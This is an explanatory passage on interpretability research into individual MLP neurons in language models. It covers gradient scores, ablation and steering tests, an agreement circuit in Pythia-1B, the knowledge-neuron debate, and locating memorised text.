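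The control is important here because each prompt has many chances to pass. The search tries thousands of groups and, for each group, every unbroken run in the ordered list of layers that contain its neurons. The shuffled groups from the eight-score comparison, which have the same sizes and layers as the real groups, explained about 3% of prompts. The real groups explained roughly three times as many.

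A prompt counts as "explained" if a few neurons account for what one layer's MLP adds. This is a narrow sense of the word, because the ablations apply only to the last token of the prompt and to the layers being tested. All the other layers and all the attention heads keep working.

Most of the explained prompts involve simple behaviours. At one setting of the search, 5,281 groups passed on ten or more held-out prompts, and a language model labelled them. Groups that complete common phrases such as "each other" covered 31.3% of the prompts explained by labelled groups, and groups that suppress a particular word covered another 19.6%. Grammar groups were only 2.9% of the groups but covered 15.3% of the prompts. Groups for retrieval and computation, which include factual recall and arithmetic, covered 2.9% of the prompts. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be too broad in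 places.

The other 89.7% of prompts could depend on larger sets of neurons, or the search could have missed the right groups. For example, the search puts each neuron in only one group at each setting, so when two mechanisms share a neuron, only one of their groups can include it. The true share of behaviour that depends on few neurons may therefore be higher than the 10.3% this method found in one model.

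### An agreement circuit of 18 neurons

An automatic search found the an-group without targeting a particular behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* started from a specific behaviour, subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, and built its list of neurons partly by hand.

Most of the candidates came from RelP scores on 400 sentence pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The researchers added a few neurons that write strongly along a direction found by another method, distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a direction in the activations so that swapping the value along it between two prompts swaps the answers. From the resulting 21 candidates, the researchers removed the neuron whose deletion mattered least, measured the rest again, and repeated this twice, which left 18. Measuring again after each removal makes this safe for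 redundant neurons, whereas dropping every neuron that looks harmless when all the others are present would have emptied the an-group.

Ten of the 18 neurons are in layers 1 to 12 (counting from 0) and respond to plural nouns at the subject position. One in layer 9, for example, has an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on other words. An attention head in layer 13 carries this information to the end of the sentence, where the other eight neurons, in layers 14 and 15, affect which verb form the model gives a higher probability.

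#### What 78% and 83% measure

The target is the agreement gap, the average log probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. In the intact model it is 3.48, and after a switch to the counterfactual sentence it is −3.48, because the other form is then correct. Setting the 18 neurons and the head to their means lowers the gap to 0.76, so

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

Copying their activations from the counterfactual sentence instead takes the gap to −2.29, so

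sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

The second number comes from patching, not from the sufficiency test in the procedure above. It is close to sufficiency in Heimersheim and Nanda's sense, a test that late components can pass easily. The head alone reaches 67% on necessity and 68% on sufficiency. Adding the neurons raises these scores by only 11 and 15 percentage points, but this understates the neurons' importance, because the subject neurons act largely through the head, whose scores already include that effect.

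Another experiment in the paper comes closer to keeping only the circuit. The researchers left the circuit unchanged and replaced the other MLP activations at the same positions and layers with values from randomly chosen sentences. If those other neurons carried much information about number, values from sentences with the opposite number should have reduced the gap. The gap was 3.54 with those values and 3.68 with values from sentences of the same number, so the other neurons in these layers evidently add little.

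The 18 neurons also compare well with the full set they were chosen from. Ablating or patching all 114,688 neuron-and-position units in the range, along with the head, gives 83% necessity and 88% sufficiency. That range excludes the first MLP, but ablating that MLP at the subject raised the model's cross-entropy on the verb by 0.82, while ablating layer 5 changed it by only −0.01. The paper suggests that the first MLP may determine whether the noun is plural and that the circuit then passes this on. If so, the circuit would not explain where the information comes from.

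Five of the eight late neurons work against agreement, and ablating all five raises the gap by 24.7%. The researchers kept them to describe the mechanism, although leaving them out of the necessity test would presumably have produced a higher number. Whether to include such neurons depends on whether the goal is to explain a behaviour or disable it.

#### Where the circuit works and where it fails

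The search and the evaluation used different sentence pairs but the same 16 subject nouns, so testing with new words was stricter. Patching the circuit gave a sufficiency of 82% with 13 new nouns and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms.

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (used for the search) | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause with the noun as its subject | 86% | 89% |
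| Relative clause with the noun as its object | 76% | 80% |
| Subject directly before the verb | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

When an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency dropped to 42%, and the patched model still preferred the original verb form. The late neurons may be active only directly after a noun, in which case other neurons choose the verb form after "often". Testing on held-out words would not have revealed this, so the procedure also includes a test on a different kind of sentence.

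A list is also specific to one version of the model. At several checkpoints during training, the researchers counted how many top-ranked subject neurons were needed to reach 50% on both measures. In Pythia-1B, the count fell from 555 at step 2,000, when the model already got 99% of the test pairs right, to 31 at the end of training. The main attention head also changed. In eight ordinary training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, the final count ranged from 6 to 58, so models with the same design can differ greatly in how concentrated a behaviour is.

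### Steering the state-capital neuron

Ablation sets a neuron to one value. Steering tries many, and so gives a more detailed check on a score. If one multiplies a neuron's activation h by a factor α, the activation changes by (α − 1)h, and the first-order estimate of the change in the target is

(α − 1) · h · ∂target/∂h

This is (α − 1) times the neuron's score with a zero baseline. If the score is 1.6, reducing the activation to 75% should lower the target by about 0.4, and setting it to zero should lower it by about 1.6. If the prediction for 75% is right but the one for zero is far off, the gradient was correct and the target changes nonlinearly with the activation. If the prediction for 75% is also wrong, there is probably a mistake in the code, or the score comes from a modified backward pass such as RelP, whose slopes may differ from the model's.

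Arora and colleagues used steering to test neurons that RelP had selected in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they took the 257 listed neurons, picked 23 with automatic descriptions that seemed especially meaningful, and sorted these into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the two neurons in the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if the group represents Texas.

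Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Those six neurons may respond to the idea of a state without affecting this answer, or the rest of the model may supply the same information. The descriptions don't show which is the case, because they are based only on what activates a neuron. Steering other neurons along with this group could test the second possibility.

Arora and colleagues selected the 23 neurons because their descriptions fitted the expected steps, and they chose a separate factor for each group. These choices limit what the experiment can prove, because with that much freedom, a few groups might have changed the answer in a plausible way by luck.

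A second experiment left less room for this. Arora and colleagues took the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079−, whose description is the word "is" when it refers to state capitals. They steered it on all 50 questions in their dataset, using the same factors from 0 to 2. Steering this one neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state for more than half of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

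The damaged model answered with the state, which is the result of the intermediate step, rather than with nonsense or "Dallas". This suggests that the model works out the state before it answers, and that the neuron helps to turn the state into its capital. The error also shows that redundancy is far from universal, since a single neuron in layer 23 can determine the answer.

The 50 questions all have the same form, so they cannot show how general the neuron's role is. One could also steer it on questions about the capitals of countries and questions about a state's largest city. If steering affected the answers about capitals but not those about largest cities, that would support the description "say a capital". As a matched control, one could steer other neurons in layer 23 that are equally active on these questions.

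### Comparison with neurons found another way

A list can also be checked against neurons found without gradient scores, such as the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. They used DAS to learn which directions in the activations control the answer to arithmetic questions, then picked the neurons whose output weights line up with those directions.

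Shilov and colleagues scored the neurons in the same layer by activation times gradient, using 256 prompts for each of four tasks, and took the top 40 neurons for each task.

| Task | Known neurons | Known neurons in the top 40 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 | 60.7% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 76.9% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81.3% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

A random sample of 40 neurons from a layer of 14,336 would include fewer than 0.1 of the 28 on average. The agreement between two such different methods is therefore strong evidence that both detect something real.

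The percentages look better for tasks with fewer known neurons partly because the list always has 40 places. Between 20 and 27 of the 40 neurons on each list are not in the reference set. Some may be errors, but others may contribute to the answer in a way that the reference method would not detect, since it requires a close match with the directions it learned. The test also supplied the right layer in advance, so it shows that the score ranks neurons well within layer 18, but not whether a search of the whole model would have found that layer.

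### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Passing these tests shows that neurons affect an answer but doesn't settle what they represent, which is the subject of the longest-running argument about gradient-selected neurons.

Dai and colleagues claimed to have found the neurons in BERT that express particular facts, about four per fact. Besides suppressing these neurons, as described earlier, they doubled the neurons' activations, which raised the right answer's probability by 31.17% on average. Doubling the activations of neurons chosen by activation size lowered it by 1.27%. Effects in both directions are better evidence for the claim than ablation alone, because damage to the model can lower the right answer's probability but will seldom raise it.

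They also checked whether the neurons were specific. Pairs of facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and pairs about different relations shared 0.09. For neurons chosen by activation size, the averages were 2.85 and 1.92.

Niu, Liu and colleagues disagreed with the interpretation in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They applied the same scoring method to the grammatical choice between "that" and "those" in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses". The method selected one neuron for plural words and one for singular words, and these results were as concentrated as those for facts. If a method finds "knowledge neurons" for a rule of grammar just as readily, finding a few for a fact is not evidence that the model stores knowledge there.

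Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words in general, including some that the search had not used, such as "several" and "both". It also affected "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but is grammatical with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons encode which words tend to occur together.

They also pointed out that large changes in probability often don't change the answer. A 29% drop lowers a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, which may still be the highest. In their grammar tests, suppressing the neurons reduced accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, from 100% to 94.8%.

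One experiment by Dai and colleagues does not fully answer this objection. They collected web texts and measured the neurons' average activation at a blanked-out word. The average was 0.485 when the text mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and the blank replaced "Dublin". It was 0.019 when the text had been collected for Ireland alone and the blank replaced a random word. A neuron that is active wherever the name of a city should come next could produce the same difference without any connection to Ireland.

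A better test would check whether ablating a neuron also impairs answers that follow from the fact. If a neuron stores the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, ablating it should also make the model less likely to complete "Dublin is the capital of" with "Ireland". Niu and colleagues applied this kind of test to rank-one model editing (ROME), a more elaborate technique that rewrites part of an MLP's weights. In GPT-2 XL, edits to facts about capitals succeeded on the original wording at least 96% of the time, but carried over to the reversed question only about a quarter of the time. Such edits seem to change which word the model predicts after a phrase more than they change the model's representation of the fact.

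Later evidence from larger models is consistent with the sceptical view. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons in Llama before it got a fact wrong. None of this counts against the scores, which estimate only how much neurons influence the probabilities, because the neurons did influence them. But showing that neurons raise the probability of "Dublin" does not show that the model stores the fact in those neurons.

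### Whether a location shows where to edit

Permanently editing the selected neurons and checking whether the model's answer changes seems to be a more practical test. Dai and colleagues edited each neuron's outgoing weights by subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons.

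The arithmetic of the edit explains much of this result. If v_old and v_new are the vectors for the two answers, the edit changes a neuron's output by

h · (8v_new − v_old)

where h is the neuron's activation. The size of the push towards the new answer depends on h and on nothing else about the neuron. It could work on a neuron that had no role in the original answer, provided that the neuron is active on the prompt. Random neurons mostly are not. The neurons chosen by activation size would have been a fairer control, since their average activation on texts about the fact was 2.47. Editing them might well have changed the answer more often, although it would also have disturbed many other prompts, because they are almost as active on random text.

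Hase and colleagues examine this kind of evidence in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), with knowledge neurons among their examples. They point out that a successful edit at the suggested location does not show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether the edit has to be made there, or whether another location would have been better. They compared localisation with editing directly and found that the location a causal method assigns to a fact does not predict where editing works best.

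The residual stream passes through every layer, so a later layer can overwrite an answer that an earlier one retrieved. The place where an edit changes the answer therefore doesn't show where the model stores the fact. The methods in that comparison locate facts by intervening on the model rather than by gradient scores, but the same argument applies to any way of choosing a location.

Editing and steering can still test a score if the neurons tested have a range of scores. For example, one can steer 20 neurons from different parts of the ranking by the same factor and check whether those with higher scores have larger effects. A clear relationship supports the ranking, while success with only the top-ranked neuron shows just that this neuron can control the output.

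### Memorised text

Text that a model has memorized word for word is a convenient test case because one can check exactly whether the model still reproduces it. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes two benchmarks that Chang, Thomason and Jia built for this in 2024. The first, INJ, measures whether a method finds a location that the researchers already know. The second, DEL, removes the neurons that a method selects and measures whether the model forgets the text.

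Each benchmark makes up for a weakness in the other. When researchers plant a text in a known location, they can check whether a method finds it, but the model may not store that text as it stores one learned in ordinary training. The deletion test uses text memorised in ordinary training, but deleting neurons may remove the text only because it damages the model generally. The main problem was specificity. Methods could find neurons that contributed to a memorised text, but removing them often made the model forget other memorised texts too.

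Ordinary text is therefore too easy a comparison for the check on unrelated behaviour. Someone removing one memorised passage should measure the effect on other memorised passages of similar length, because those are the most likely to share neurons with it. Similarly, the side effects of removing a fact about one country's capital are most likely to appear in facts about other capitals.

MLP neurons may also be only part of the mechanism. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) looked for memorisation in three Pythia models by training small image-recognition networks to classify patterns in the attention weights. It left out MLPs, partly because reciting a passage depends on links between the opening words and the continuation, and attention makes these links. If the model can still recite a passage after every high-scoring neuron is ablated, the next step is to ablate attention heads as well, before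 concluding that the scores were wrong.
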